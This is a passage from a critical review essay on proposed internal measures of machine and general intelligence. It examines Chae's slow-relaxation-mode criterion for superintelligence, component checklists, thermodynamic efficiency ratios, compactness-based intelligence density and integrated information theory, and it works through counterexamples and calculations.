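with optional random noise. Φ is a landscape, and the first term moves the state downhill on it. G adjusts how readily the state moves in different directions. R is a circulating flow, which keeps the state moving when there is no longer any downhill. In the simulations the landscape is

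Φ(x) = (κ/4) × (‖x‖² − r*²)²

where ‖x‖ is the distance of the state from the origin and stands for the system's overall activity. The landscape is lowest wherever that distance equals the target r*, so the bottom of the valley is a circle when N = 2 and a sphere or its higher-dimensional equivalent otherwise. Chae calls it the shell. The constant κ sets how steep the sides are. With κ and r* both equal to 1, a state at distance 1.1 feels a pull of 0.231 inwards, and a state at distance 0.9 feels a push of 0.171 outwards.

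For the circulating flow, Chae uses R(x) = Ωx, where Ω is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning its entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. This flow pushes the state at right angles to its position, so it changes the state's direction from the origin but not its distance. The resulting motion resembles a point circling the origin forever, except that a point pushed outwards returns to its old distance.

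Chae next examines what happens to small disturbances by computing the Jacobian and its N eigenvalues at each point of the trajectory. Each eigenvalue's relaxation rate λ is minus its real part. A disturbance halves in about a third of a time unit if its rate is 2, and in about 35 time units if its rate is 0.02. Physicists call the slow end of such a range the infrared, a word that appears in the titles of several papers on this subject.

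Chae collects the rates from many points along the trajectory and calls their distribution the time-scale density of states. He then chooses a small cutoff, λc, and defines

W_slow(λc) = the share of relaxation rates between 0 and λc

By Chae's criterion, a system is superintelligent if W_slow does not shrink towards zero as N grows without limit, while overall activity remains strongly stabilised. A system in which half the modes were slow at every size would pass, but one that always had five slow modes would fail, because five is 6 per cent of 80 modes but half a per cent of 960. Chae calls this combination metastability, meaning that the system is rigid in its overall activity and soft in nearly every other direction. Other authors usually use the term for a system that moves among temporary patterns.

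If a disturbance dies out at once, the system can't use it later, and if it grows, it soon overwhelms everything else. A disturbance along a direction with a rate near zero can last, so a system with many such directions can retain many pieces of information. That is a sensible reason to look at these rates, but the ability to store information falls well short of intelligence, since a notebook has it too.

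The criterion is also awkward to apply, because it describes what happens as N grows. A particular brain or computer has only one size, so a researcher would have to decide what the same system would look like if it were ten times bigger.

### The simulations

Chae simulated the equation with κ = 1, r* = 1, a circulation strength of 1, slightly uneven G and no noise. Each run started near the origin and took up to 300,000 steps of 0.001 time units. The state quickly reached the shell and kept moving around it. In a two-dimensional projection, it traced a ring whose radius averaged 0.356, with a standard deviation of 0.051.

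In longer runs of 1.2 million steps, he varied the system's size, N, and set the cutoff at 0.02. The number of slow modes grew roughly in proportion to N, and W_slow was at least 0.99 even for moderate N. He also measured the trajectory's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions it spreads over, which was about 38 for N = 80, 98 for N = 240 and 242 for N = 960. He reports that W_slow was close to zero without the circulating flow and concludes that circulation is essential.

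Chae describes these results as direct numerical evidence for superintelligence as a distinct dynamical phase. Yet the simulated system is only a point moving around a sphere. It receives no input, learns nothing and answers no questions, but the criterion would still classify it as superintelligent once N is large enough.

### A rotation that passes

The following calculation isn't in Chae's paper, but it uses only his equations. Take the isotropic case, in which G treats every direction alike, and put the state on the shell at distance r from the origin. The Jacobian is then

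J = −2κ xxᵀ + Ω

The first term pulls the system back when its overall activity changes, and the second rotates it.

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. The diagonal entries of Ω are all zero and those of xxᵀ add up to r², so the relaxation rates add up to 2κr², however large the system is. None of the rates can be negative, because an eigenvector v of length 1 has relaxation rate 2κ|x·v|². Ω doesn't affect this formula because it is antisymmetric, so it contributes only to the imaginary part of an eigenvalue.

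So the system has a fixed total to divide among N rates that are all zero or more, and each rate above the cutoff uses up more than λc of it. This gives

share of rates above the cutoff ≤ 2κr² ÷ (N × λc)

With κ = r = 1 and λc = 0.02, at most 100 of the N rates can exceed the cutoff. At N = 10,000, at least 99 per cent of the modes are therefore slow, and this minimum share approaches 100 per cent as N grows. With a stricter cutoff of λc = 0.0002, at most 10,000 rates can exceed it, so large enough systems still pass.

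The second half of the criterion also holds, because rotation does not change the state's distance from the origin and a disturbance to that distance decays at a rate of 2κr². Any antisymmetric matrix works, including one with random entries. A rotation that solves no task therefore meets the criterion, so the criterion is not sufficient for superintelligence or for any kind of intelligence.

A two-variable system shows how circulation affects the relaxation rates. At the state (1, 0), with κ = 1 and rotation speed w, the Jacobian has top row (−2, −w) and bottom row (w, 0). With no rotation, the rates are 2 and 0. At w = 0.6 they are 1.8 and 0.2, and at w = 2 they are both 1. They always add up to 2. Here rotation speeds up the one existing slow mode and doesn't create another.

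This casts doubt on Chae's report that W_slow is close to zero without circulation. If R = 0, the state settles on the shell and stops. His Jacobian then has one rate well above zero, for overall activity, and N − 1 rates of exactly zero, even with the uneven G of his simulations. W_slow is therefore 1 − 1/N, which is above 0.99 when N is more than 100. Chae is right that the state stops moving, but that does not make its modes fast. If someone pushes the state sideways along the shell, it stays where it was pushed because the relaxation rate in that direction is zero.

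The discrepancy may come from how the software counted the rates. A state that starts near the origin approaches the shell from the inside, where the sideways rates are very slightly negative, and W_slow counts only rates of zero or above. A program that discarded negative rates would miss nearly all the slow modes. This explanation is a guess, but the result follows from the equations.

The effective dimensions aren't evidence of anything beyond rotation either. Once on the shell, the state rotates in N/2 separate planes (for even N), at a constant speed in each. If it starts in a random direction, its effective dimension over a long enough run will be about N/2. In a shorter run, planes with nearly the same rotation speed can't be told apart, which would lower the figure, especially in large systems.

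| N | W_slow without circulation | Lowest possible W_slow with any rotation | Effective dimension reported by Chae | Effective dimension of a rotation watched for long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98.8% | no guarantee | 38 | about 40 |
| 240 | 99.6% | 58% | 98 | about 120 |
| 960 | 99.9% | 90% | 242 | about 480 |

The amount of activity in each plane never changes, so the state never visits most of the shell. Chae is therefore wrong to say that the trajectory densely fills it.

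The momentary rates can also be misleading. In the two-number example with w = 2, a push along the circle never fades, because two states on the circle turn at the same speed and stay the same distance apart. Yet both rates are 1, which suggests that every disturbance fades quickly. If one counted the disturbances that persist, instead of using the Jacobian at each moment, every rotation would have N − 1 of them and would pass even more easily.

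### Possible replies

Chae comes closest to answering this objection when he notes that many systems have slow modes without being critical. To tell a critical system from one that merely has flat directions, he fits the density of rates near zero to a power law, λ^α. He finds exponents between about 0.6 and 1.0 across several system sizes and settings, and takes this as a sign of collective criticality.

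The exponent isn't part of Chae's criterion. He could add it, but a positive exponent means the density falls towards zero as the rates get slower, which is hard to reconcile with an accumulation near zero. Within the range where the power law holds, halving the cutoff would divide W_slow by between 3 and 4. Chae also says a second method gives consistent exponents, but the formula he uses for it is the standard one for a density that decreases as the rates get larger, so it is hard to know what the agreement means. And the exponents come from a system that rotates on a sphere, so they can't show that it does anything a rotation doesn't.

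A defender might reply that the criterion applies only to a "cognitive system" governed by the equation, and that a bare rotation is not one. This would save the criterion, but only by using the word "cognitive" to make the distinction that the slow modes were supposed to make. It would also exclude Chae's own simulations.

One could test the theory without settling any of this by checking whether systems with a higher W_slow solve more problems. Chae makes no such prediction. He cites recordings from the cortex in which neural activity stays close to a surface with few dimensions. Brains compensate quickly for disturbances within that surface and adapt slowly to those that require new patterns of activity. He thinks his theory explains this, but the recordings fit it only loosely, because they show a small number of collective modes, while the criterion requires a number that grows in proportion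 to the size of the system.

Chae also treats language as a projection of the internal state, as a shadow is a projection of an object. Different states can produce the same words, and a system can change a great deal internally while its words stay the same. He agrees with Block that two systems could talk alike and differ in intelligence. But this view makes the theory harder to test. If a system had a high W_slow and gave foolish answers, a defender could always say that its understanding was lost in the projection into language.

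### What Chae says about intelligence in general

In a companion paper, *Cognitive Field Theory*, Chae (2026) extends the account to learning, memory and intelligence of every kind. He uses the same equation of motion and explains that any sufficiently regular flow can be split into a downhill part and a remainder. This makes the equation very general, which he regards as a strength. In the earlier paper he compares his equations to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but those rule out most imaginable electric and magnetic fields. Chae's equation rules out almost nothing, because any smooth motion can satisfy it, including that of a pendulum with friction. Anything the theory implies about intelligence therefore has to come from the relaxation rates.

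The main new idea is a feedback from slow modes to the system's overall state. Left alone, that overall state fades at some rate r. The slow modes absorb part of it and return it later, so it fades more slowly than it otherwise would. Chae calls the remaining rate the cognitive forgetting gap:

forgetting gap = r − the total of (density of modes at rate λ) ÷ λ, over all rates

Slower modes count for more, because the density is divided by the rate. If the density is the same at every rate, with value ρ₀, the formula becomes

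forgetting gap = r − ρ₀ × ln(fastest rate ÷ slowest rate)

For illustration, let r = 1 and ρ₀ = 0.1. If the fastest mode is 1,000 times faster than the slowest, the gap is about 0.31. If it is 10,000 times faster, the gap is about 0.08, and the system responds to a steady input about four times as strongly. Chae thinks brains and capable machines operate where the gap is small but above zero.

A flat density also produces memory in which the influence of a past event falls in proportion to 1/t, so it is a tenth as strong after ten times as long. Chae treats this slow decline as the mark of the highest form of cognition. The simulations in his earlier paper don't have it. If every mode is equally influential, his formula implies that the simulations' exponents of 0.6 to 1.0 would make the influence 40 to 100 times weaker after ten times as long.

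W_slow is an unweighted count, so it relies on the assumption that every mode is equally influential. A system could have a million slow modes but no useful memory if none of them affected its behaviour. *Infrared Relaxation Modes and the Emergence of Collective Order in Neural Dynamics* (2026) similarly states that a nearly flat density of rates, counted without weighting each mode by its effect on the response, establishes neither a 1/t memory nor collective order.

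The cutoff is also a matter of choice. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) computes relaxation rates for the language model Mamba-370M. It marks the slow region at 0.05 instead of 0.02 and describes the line as only a visual guide. For a finite system, the choice could determine how many modes count as slow.

*Cognitive Field Theory* arranges living things and machines in four levels. Microorganisms and simple biochemical networks are at the first level, where activity is stable but leaves little trace. Many invertebrates are at the second, where some disturbances last longer. Birds and many mammals are at the third, where memory feeds back strongly into present activity. The fourth level, where the density of slow modes is nearly flat, includes higher primates, humans, large language models and hypothetical superintelligent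 systems. Chae presents the classification as schematic rather than strict, and he doesn't derive it from relaxation rates measured in these animals.

The companion paper is hard to reconcile with what Chae wrote in February. He said then that standard recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into their own inputs, already have forms of general intelligence but lack the extensive slow modes that superintelligence requires. He placed humans in an intermediate regime and said that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no mechanism to maintain long-lived internal states. The companion paper puts humans, language models and superintelligent systems on the same level, differing by degree, which leaves little of the sharp transition that was supposed to define superintelligence.

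Chae supports the new placement with measurements on the Pythia family of language models, in which slow modes build up during training. These measurements at least involve learning, which the rotation lacks. *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes the relaxation rates that an architecture provides before training from those that training produces. A criterion based on the difference would exclude a random rotation. It would still need evidence that the difference is related to intelligence, and a way to define the rates for a network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers.

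### Are slow modes necessary?

Slow modes might still be necessary for intelligence, even though they are not sufficient. Chae argues that when most disturbances fade quickly, a system collapses into a few narrow patterns, however much computing power it has. But long memory doesn't require slow relaxation. A light switch springs back quickly from any small push, yet it will stay on or off for years. It keeps its setting because it has two stable positions, and it takes a large push to move it between them.

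Digital computers work the same way. Their circuits keep driving each voltage back towards the value that represents a 0 or a 1, so small disturbances vanish almost immediately. By Chae's measure, a machine built entirely from such circuits would have hardly any slow modes, but with enough storage it could run any program, including Chae's simulation.

Chae could reply that the relevant state is the numbers in the program, not the voltages. But then the same machine has almost no slow modes when described as circuits and a great many when described as a simulation. Block's simulated brain has the same ambiguity, since its trajectory matches a real brain's only if one looks at the simulated neurons and ignores the hardware. Chae's criterion gives no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

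## What other internal properties have been proposed?

Chae's relaxation rates describe how a system's state changes. Other researchers propose assessing intelligence by a system's components, by how much it achieves per unit of information it destroys, or by how compactly it stores its abilities. Each proposal needs a defined measurement, and it is an alternative to testing only if researchers can make that measurement without scoring the system's outputs.

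### Lists of components

Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that benchmark scores mix capacity with exposure, and propose checking a system for five components instead. Embodied sensory fusion combines several senses with the system's own action in the world. Core directives are built-in drives, such as keeping enough energy, from which the system derives its other goals. Dynamic schemata are pieces of organised knowledge that the system can revise separately. A multi-expert architecture consists of specialised parts that exchange information. An orchestration layer coordinates those parts and monitors the system's thinking. A system's level is the number of components it has, though some combinations don't count.

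They graded four systems from published descriptions, without testing them. One is a leading language model that also handles images and reasons step by step, and another is a robot-control model of the same type as RT-2. The other two are cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind. Soar chooses actions by rules and deliberates when the rules don't settle a decision. LIDA, which its designers have only partly implemented, has many small processes that compete for attention.

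| Component | What would count as evidence | Language model | Robot model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied sensory fusion | One representation shared by at least two senses, one of them acquired through the system's own action | No | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Core directives | Exploration that continues without outside reward, and subgoals derived from the drives | No | No | No | Partial |
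| Dynamic schemata | Revising one piece of knowledge without full retraining, and applying existing knowledge in a new domain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-expert architecture | Specialised parts that influence each other in both directions | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestration layer | Noticing and correcting its own errors unprompted | Partial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Level | | At most 1 | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 |

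Under the proposal's own rules, the language model's level should be 0. A multi-expert architecture counts only if the system also has sensory fusion or dynamic schemata, and an orchestration layer counts only if the system also has both dynamic schemata and a multi-expert architecture. The language model has neither sensory fusion nor dynamic schemata, so its partial marks for the other two properties don't count.

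Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept that the language model is far more capable than Soar, and say that this gap between capability and architecture is the point of their paper. But if the more capable systems score lower, they need another reason to think the score is related to intelligence. They argue that the human brain is the only system known to have general intelligence, so its organisation is evidence of what works. The brain is fair evidence for one way of being intelligent, but it doesn't rule out others. Block's Martians, whose minds work differently from ours, might lack several of these components and still be intelligent enough to publish in our journals.

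The list also relies on outputs. Subasioglu and Subasioglu concede that their criteria describe behaviour, but argue that behaviour is acceptable evidence when only one kind of structure could produce it. For example, they say that a system needs structured, addressable knowledge to revise one piece of it without retraining. That may be true, but the adding program that looks up its sums in a table has addressable knowledge too. Anyone can change the entry for 47 and 38 and leave the other 9,999 alone. The table fails only the other half of the criterion, applying knowledge in a new domain, and a tester can check that without looking inside the system.

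For a trained network, they also want researchers to find the features that realise a component, remove or amplify them, and show that the relevant behaviour changes. They think a truly intelligent system keeps activating and recombining its representations when it has no task, and that only a fraction of this activity reaches deliberate thought. Testing for such activity would come closer to measuring internal dynamics, and a researcher could do it without asking the system anything. An ordinary language model would fail this test, since it computes nothing between requests.

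Subasioglu and Subasioglu name a sixth quality, interconnectedness, but have no independent way to measure it. Anatomists can locate the brain's networks before anyone measures how strongly they interact. In an artificial system, researchers would have to identify the modules partly by how they work together, so measuring integration between them would be circular. They consider integrated information the natural candidate for a measure but don't adopt it, because nobody can compute it for systems this large and its use on artificial ones is contested. They therefore regard all five components as necessary for "true intelligence" but leave open whether the five are sufficient.

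*AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) gives a shorter list. Wang and Ji consider a system intelligent only if it can create new categories (generativity), reconcile conflicting ones and give reasons (coordination), and keep a continuous identity by explaining its changes of mind (sustaining). They describe generativity as a falsifiable criterion and sustaining as a testable requirement. But their illustrations of coordination and sustaining are mostly things people say. In their examples, a student who cites the theorem understands, but one who only answers "because it is A" doesn't. Nor does a student who says that the Earth is round today and flat tomorrow, and can't explain the change. Block's table could produce both the citation and the explanation, provided both fell within the hour, so such answers can't show that a system has the depth Wang and Ji are looking for.

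### Work per unit of information

A physical measure looks more promising, because heat and energy don't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, starts from the cost of erasing information. If a machine resets a memory cell to 0 whatever the cell held before, the old value is gone. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit in this way must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Fagan extends this result to other physical quantities and defines intelligence over a period of time as

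χ = W_causal ÷ I_irr

I_irr is the information the system processes irreversibly, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). W_causal is the work the system causes in its surroundings. The calculation compares what happens with what would have happened if the system had stayed passive, so work done by an avalanche the system only observed doesn't count.

This makes the external effect half of the definition, whether or not producing it takes intelligence. A tripwire that erases one bit and sets off an explosion releasing a million joules would score about 1.4 million joules per nat. A chess computer that erases 10^15 bits to choose a move, then uses one joule to push the piece, would score about 1.4 × 10^−15 joules per nat, so by this definition the tripwire is 10^21 times more intelligent.

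Fagan has a second version for cases like this:

χ_goal = W_goal ÷ I_irr

Here an operator, π_G, keeps only the part of the effect relevant to a goal, which someone outside the system specifies. If the goal is to win at chess, the operator presumably discards the explosion. But pushing a piece to a winning square takes the same work as pushing it to a losing one. The operator therefore has to contain all the knowledge of which moves are good, and the physics accounts only for the energy used.

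The score also depends on where one draws the system's boundary and which internal states one treats as different. Fagan prefers the description of the system that maximises its intelligence and a companion ratio. Choosing a description by the score it produces seems a little circular.

Fagan's companion ratio divides the same work by the information the system preserves. He calls this ratio consciousness but makes no claim about experience. He takes a high value to mean that the system relies on lasting internal structure, which resembles Chae's slow modes. But a system that preserves more information to do the same work scores lower, because preserved information is in the denominator.

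Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that Fagan's numerator measures outward effects rather than the quality of a system's internal model. Crystals and hurricanes are orderly too, so he wants to count only structure that helps a system predict or control what matters to it. He defines useful structure as

C_u = I(M; Z | H)

M is the system's internal state, Z is whatever future conditions matter for its survival or goals, and H is the history of its observations and actions. The formula gives the number of bits that M reveals about Z beyond what H reveals already. Efficiency is then the gain in useful structure per unit of energy dissipated while learning:

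I_eff = ΔC_u ÷ W_diss

The goal enters through Z, because a researcher has to decide which conditions matter before saying which bits are useful. Djordjevic acknowledges that physics alone doesn't determine which conditions matter.

He illustrates the idea with three imaginary agents. In each of eight rounds, the agent observes two bits, one that determines which action is safe and one that is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule, another memorises all four combinations, and the third remembers only the irrelevant bit. He calculates energy use at Landauer's minimum, counting one unit per erasure. He measures capability by adaptive reach, the probability of success across a range of environments, which he estimates here from 1,000 environments with different amounts of irrelevant detail.

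| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Erasures | Useful bits per erasure | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memorises a table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Remembers the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The useful-structure score excludes the irrelevant bit, but it gives the rule and the table the same value, even though the structural view depends on distinguishing them. The rule is more efficient only because Djordjevic assumes that it requires two erasures per round and the table three. Adaptive reach distinguishes them more clearly, but it is a behavioural measure.

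C_u is also difficult to apply to a trained network. If the weights are fixed and nothing is random, anyone who knows the network and its history H can compute its state M. Knowing M then adds no information, except perhaps from the latest observation, so C_u is close to zero however much the network has learned. Djordjevic expects a positive value because M draws on earlier learning that H leaves out. This holds if the weights are also treated as unknown, as they would be in a study of many networks trained in different environments, but C_u would then describe the collection rather than any one network.

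A network that has stopped learning also has zero efficiency by the second formula, because ΔC_u is zero. Djordjevic accepts this and says that I_eff measures learning, while C_u and adaptive reach describe a system already in use. He proposes a useful test of C_u: among systems that use the same hardware on related tasks, it should predict success on unfamiliar cases better than the number of parameters, the energy used or the total information learned.

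Both ratios can change with the hardware, even if the program stays the same. For example, halving the energy a chip wastes would double the I_eff of any program that learns on it. This is a reason not to call I_eff intelligence, and Djordjevic keeps it separate from capability.

### Compactness

The two adding programs differ most obviously in length. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this difference into a measure called intelligence density:

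intelligence density = log₂ N ÷ C

C is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system, including its stored data. For a neural network, C is the total size of the weights. N is the number of independent outputs the system can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely helps in describing the other.

Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of all products of two one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so it takes up 700 bits. The schoolbook procedure needs this table plus roughly 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying, or 800 bits altogether. With longer numbers, a full table has to grow and the procedure stays the same:

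| Digits in each number | Pairs of numbers | Size of table | Density of table | Size of procedure | Density of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 700 bits | 0.0095 | 800 bits | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 140,000 bits | 0.000095 | 800 bits | 0.017 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 20 million bits | 0.000001 | 800 bits | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 7 × 10^21 bits | 10^−20 | 800 bits | 0.083 |

These figures correct Choi's, which allow only 7 bits per entry in the two-digit table, though products as large as 9,801 need 14. Choi also reports a density of 0.00005, but Choi's own numbers give 0.00019. The table above follows Choi in counting pairs of numbers rather than different products. Counting different products would lower the first densities by about a fifth, because the 100 one-digit pairs have only 37 different products. Neither the corrections nor the counting method affects the pattern.

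At one digit the table is slightly denser than the procedure, and a single logic gate, with a density of 0.25, is denser than the procedure until the numbers have 31 digits. Choi therefore classifies systems by how they scale, not by their density at one size. In Choi's terms, a system knows a subject if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger while its description stays fixed, and it memorises if its description has to grow with the number of outputs. Block's table memorises by this definition. A version covering 100-word conversations from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a density of about 10^−400.

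The definition even distinguishes between systems that never memorise. A chip that adds two n-bit numbers needs about twice as many gates when n doubles, so its density stays constant. Choi says that this chip computes sums without knowing addition, whereas a program that reuses one carrying rule for numbers of any length does know it. The two give identical answers for numbers the chip can handle, so this view is fully structural.

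Choi's density measure still relies on outputs, because N is the number of independent outputs, and on someone checking them, because the formula doesn't measure whether they are correct. A 50-bit program that repeats the two numbers it receives has as many independent outputs as there are pairs of numbers. Its description is a sixteenth as long as the multiplication procedure's, so its density is sixteen times as high and also grows without limit. Choi can exclude this program only by requiring correct outputs, as the paper's informal account of knowing does.

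Choi classes language models and human brains as systems that know, on the grounds that their descriptions stay fixed while their possible outputs multiply. The repeating program shows that this isn't enough. We would have to check whether the answers stay correct as the questions get longer, which Choi suggests doing by asking questions beyond the range the system could have stored. This is sensible and resembles Shieber's argument about memorising machines, but it tests the system's behaviour rather than its internal dynamics.

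### Bennett's objection

Measures of compactness have the same problem that Bennett raised about Legg and Hutter's reference computer and also finds in Chollet's measure. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) explains that simplicity is a property of a program's form, or how it is written, while generalisation is a property of its function, or what it does when run. The relationship between form and function depends on the interpreter, which turns the written program into behaviour.

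Choi's paper came later, but the multiplication example is easy to adapt to a computer whose built-in instructions include the complete two-digit table. On that machine, a program that looks up a product might need only 10 bits, for a density of 1.3, while the schoolbook procedure might still need 800 bits, for a density of 0.017. This reverses the ranking, although both programs do what they did before.

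Choi has two possible replies. One is that the contrast between knowing and memorising doesn't depend on density at any particular size. A built-in table covers only a fixed range, so for long enough numbers the look-up program has to grow again, whichever computer runs it. This reply works, but only for how density behaves as the numbers grow without limit. When comparing two actual networks on problems of limited size, the result would still depend on how length was measured.

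The other reply is to include the interpreter in the description, since Choi says the system's boundary should contain everything that contributes to the output. Bennett would answer that this never ends. Hardware interprets software, physics interprets hardware, and he sees no way to know where the stack stops.

Bennett accepts that simpler models usually generalise better. But he argues that, in principle, every rule could take an equally simple form, so this connection needs an explanation. His explanation is that physical systems can hold only a finite amount of information and processes such as natural selection favour systems that predict well, so rules that apply widely end up with simple forms. If he is right, compactness may be good evidence of generality in systems shaped by these pressures, without being what makes a system general.

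Bennett recommends assessing a rule by its weakness rather than its simplicity, meaning how little it rules out while still meeting the requirements of the task. In experiments with binary arithmetic, learners that preferred weak rules generalised better than those that preferred simple ones. The size of the advantage is less clear. In his thesis, Bennett reports that they generalised at 110 to 500 per cent of the rate, which is 1.1 to 5 times as well, but in his survey of the field he describes a 110 to 500 per cent improvement, which would be 2.1 to 6 times.

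These experiments ran real but small learning programs, and Bennett lists the main result among his peer-reviewed conference papers. The component lists, the physical ratios and intelligence density have all circulated as preprints, without peer review. They also rely less on working systems. Subasioglu and Subasioglu graded their systems from descriptions, Djordjevic's agents are imaginary, and Choi's figures are calculations and rough estimates. Fagan's most detailed calculations concern a quantum detector and an observer near a black hole.

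However, Bennett's alternative doesn't provide an internal measure. Weakness depends on which behaviours a rule allows, so to measure it in a trained network, a researcher would have to work out what the network could do in untested cases.

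## Does integrated information measure intelligence or something else?

Unlike Bennett's weakness measure, integrated information depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. It measures how much a whole system's causal workings exceed those of its parts taken separately. Anyone who knows those workings can in principle calculate it without scoring the system's answers.

Integrated information is meant to measure consciousness, or subjective experience, rather than intelligence. The measure comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. IIT is the best-developed attempt to assess a mental property from internal causal structure alone, but its proponents think a machine could have every human ability without being conscious.

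### Being and doing

Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, distinguish what a system does, such as reacting to stimuli or answering hard questions, from what it is, meaning its causal structure. They hold that consciousness depends only on this structure. For example, a person and a camera can both find a dot on a blank screen and fix on it, but the person also experiences an extended space full of places that touch, overlap or contain one another. Albantakis and Tononi argue that if nothing inside the camera could account for such an experience, its success with the dot is irrelevant to whether it is conscious.

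Proponents of integrated information theory define general ability by what a system does, not by what it experiences. They think artificial general intelligence may soon match any human capacity and still experience nothing. In their view, an ordinary computer would remain unconscious whatever program it ran, because the physical machine probably consists of many separate parts, each with little causal structure. If so, an assessor who followed the theory would examine the chips and reach much the same verdict whether they were running a language model or a calculator.

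Albantakis and Tononi combine a structural view of consciousness with something close to a behavioural view of ability. But they reserve true goals and intentions for conscious beings. Someone who thinks intelligence requires true goals could therefore argue that intelligence also depends on a system's structure, though Albantakis and Tononi don't make that argument themselves.

The theory also leaves out a system's surroundings. Lopez and Montemayor (2024), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, object that this makes it hard to explain why seeing something is more informative than dreaming about it. The omission matters even more for intelligence, since most of the problems an intelligent system has to solve are outside it.

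Integrated information could still be evidence of intelligence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, calls consciousness and intelligence independent in principle. But it also argues that the features used as markers in theories of consciousness overlap closely with the architecture that general intelligence needs, though it describes this as its most speculative part.

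### The whole minus the parts

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, give a simple version of the calculation. First, find how many bits the present state of the whole system reveals about its next state. Then divide the system into parts, do the same for each part on its own, and subtract:

integrated information = bits for the whole − total bits for the parts

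Suppose a system has two units, each either on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. At each step, each unit copies the other, so (on, off) becomes (off, on). Knowing the current state of both units is enough to predict the next state of both, which gives 2 bits of information. Knowing only one unit's current state gives 0 bits about that unit's next state, because that depends on the other unit. The integrated information is the difference between the whole and the sum of its parts, 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

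If each unit copies itself instead, the whole system's state still gives 2 bits of information about its next state. But each unit now predicts its own next state perfectly, which gives 1 bit per unit, so the integrated information is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. The two systems retain information equally well, so integration is different from the memory that Chae's slow modes are supposed to provide.

The value also depends on the time step between observations. Units that copy each other return to their original states after two steps, so an observer who checks only every second step can't tell the two systems apart, and the formula gives 0 for both. IIT deals with this by using whichever time step gives the highest value.

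A system with more than two units can be divided in more than one way. Suppose four units form two pairs, and the units in each pair copy each other. The whole system generates 4 bits and each pair generates 2, so the whole generates no more than the two pairs do separately. The theory uses the division where the whole exceeds its parts by the least, after adjusting for the size of the parts, so these four units are not integrated as a group even though each pair is. The theory calls the group of units with the highest integrated information the main complex.

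### Why nobody can calculate it for a brain

The only way to be certain of finding the weakest division is to try them all. There are 5 ways to divide 3 units into groups, 115,975 ways to divide 10, and about 10 billion ways to divide 16. At a billion divisions a second, the search would take about 14 hours for 20 units and about 27 million years for 30. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which Edlund and colleagues estimate can be divided in about 4.8 × 10^457 ways. Finding the main complex also requires repeating the search for smaller groups of units.

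The current, more demanding version, IIT 4.0, measures how much a system's current state reveals about both its previous state and its next one (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, *Integrated information theory*, 2026). It compares overlapping parts of the system, along with different ways of describing each part as a set of components, and selects the description with the highest score, φ. This identifies which part of the system is conscious. A second measure, Φ, adds up the integrated information across that part's causal structure to give the amount of consciousness.

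IIT 4.0 also considers one-way cuts, which remove one part's influence on another but not the reverse. There are 150 cuts for four units and 1,061 for five. With one-way cuts, a system needs feedback to count as integrated. Suppose one unit is random and a second unit copies it. Under the simple formula, the whole carries 1 bit of information and the parts carry none, so the pair scores 1 bit. IIT 4.0 gives it 0 because the second unit has no influence on the first, so a cut in that direction removes nothing.

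Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. They also argue that Φ isn't well defined for such systems, because its formulas assume that the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. That assumption fails for brains under the usual ways of describing them. Researchers who work with brain recordings therefore use proxies, such as the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. In simple models, changing one setting often raises some proxies and lowers others.

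In very small networks φ can be calculated exactly, but a small change in one cut's loss can make it jump. Under the theory, φ is the total loss from the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection. Suppose one cut loses 0.60 bits over two connections, or 0.30 each, and another loses 1.24 bits over four, or 0.31 each. Then φ is 0.60. If the first cut's loss rises to 0.64, or 0.32 per connection, the second cut has the smaller loss per connection and φ becomes 1.24.

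He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found a four-unit network in which an arbitrarily small fall in one unit's reliability reduces φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33. Such a change would hardly affect what the network does, so it would be strange to say that its intelligence had fallen by 70 per cent.

A high Φ doesn't require any activity either. Barrett and colleagues discuss a flat grid of logic gates, all inactive and each connected to its neighbours. Its Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. They reply that the grid would have only a minimal experience, of unchanging empty space. This may be reasonable as a claim about consciousness, but an inactive grid solves no problems, however large it is. Like the rotation that meets Chae's criterion, the grid shows that a high score is not sufficient for intelligence.

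### Agents that evolved

High integration might still accompany ability in systems that have to perform tasks. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, doubt that integration has much to do with what a system does, since its definition excludes inputs and outputs. They add that this exclusion makes it hard to see why consciousness would have evolved. Two research groups, both including Tononi, tested the connection between integration and ability by evolving simulated agents called animats.

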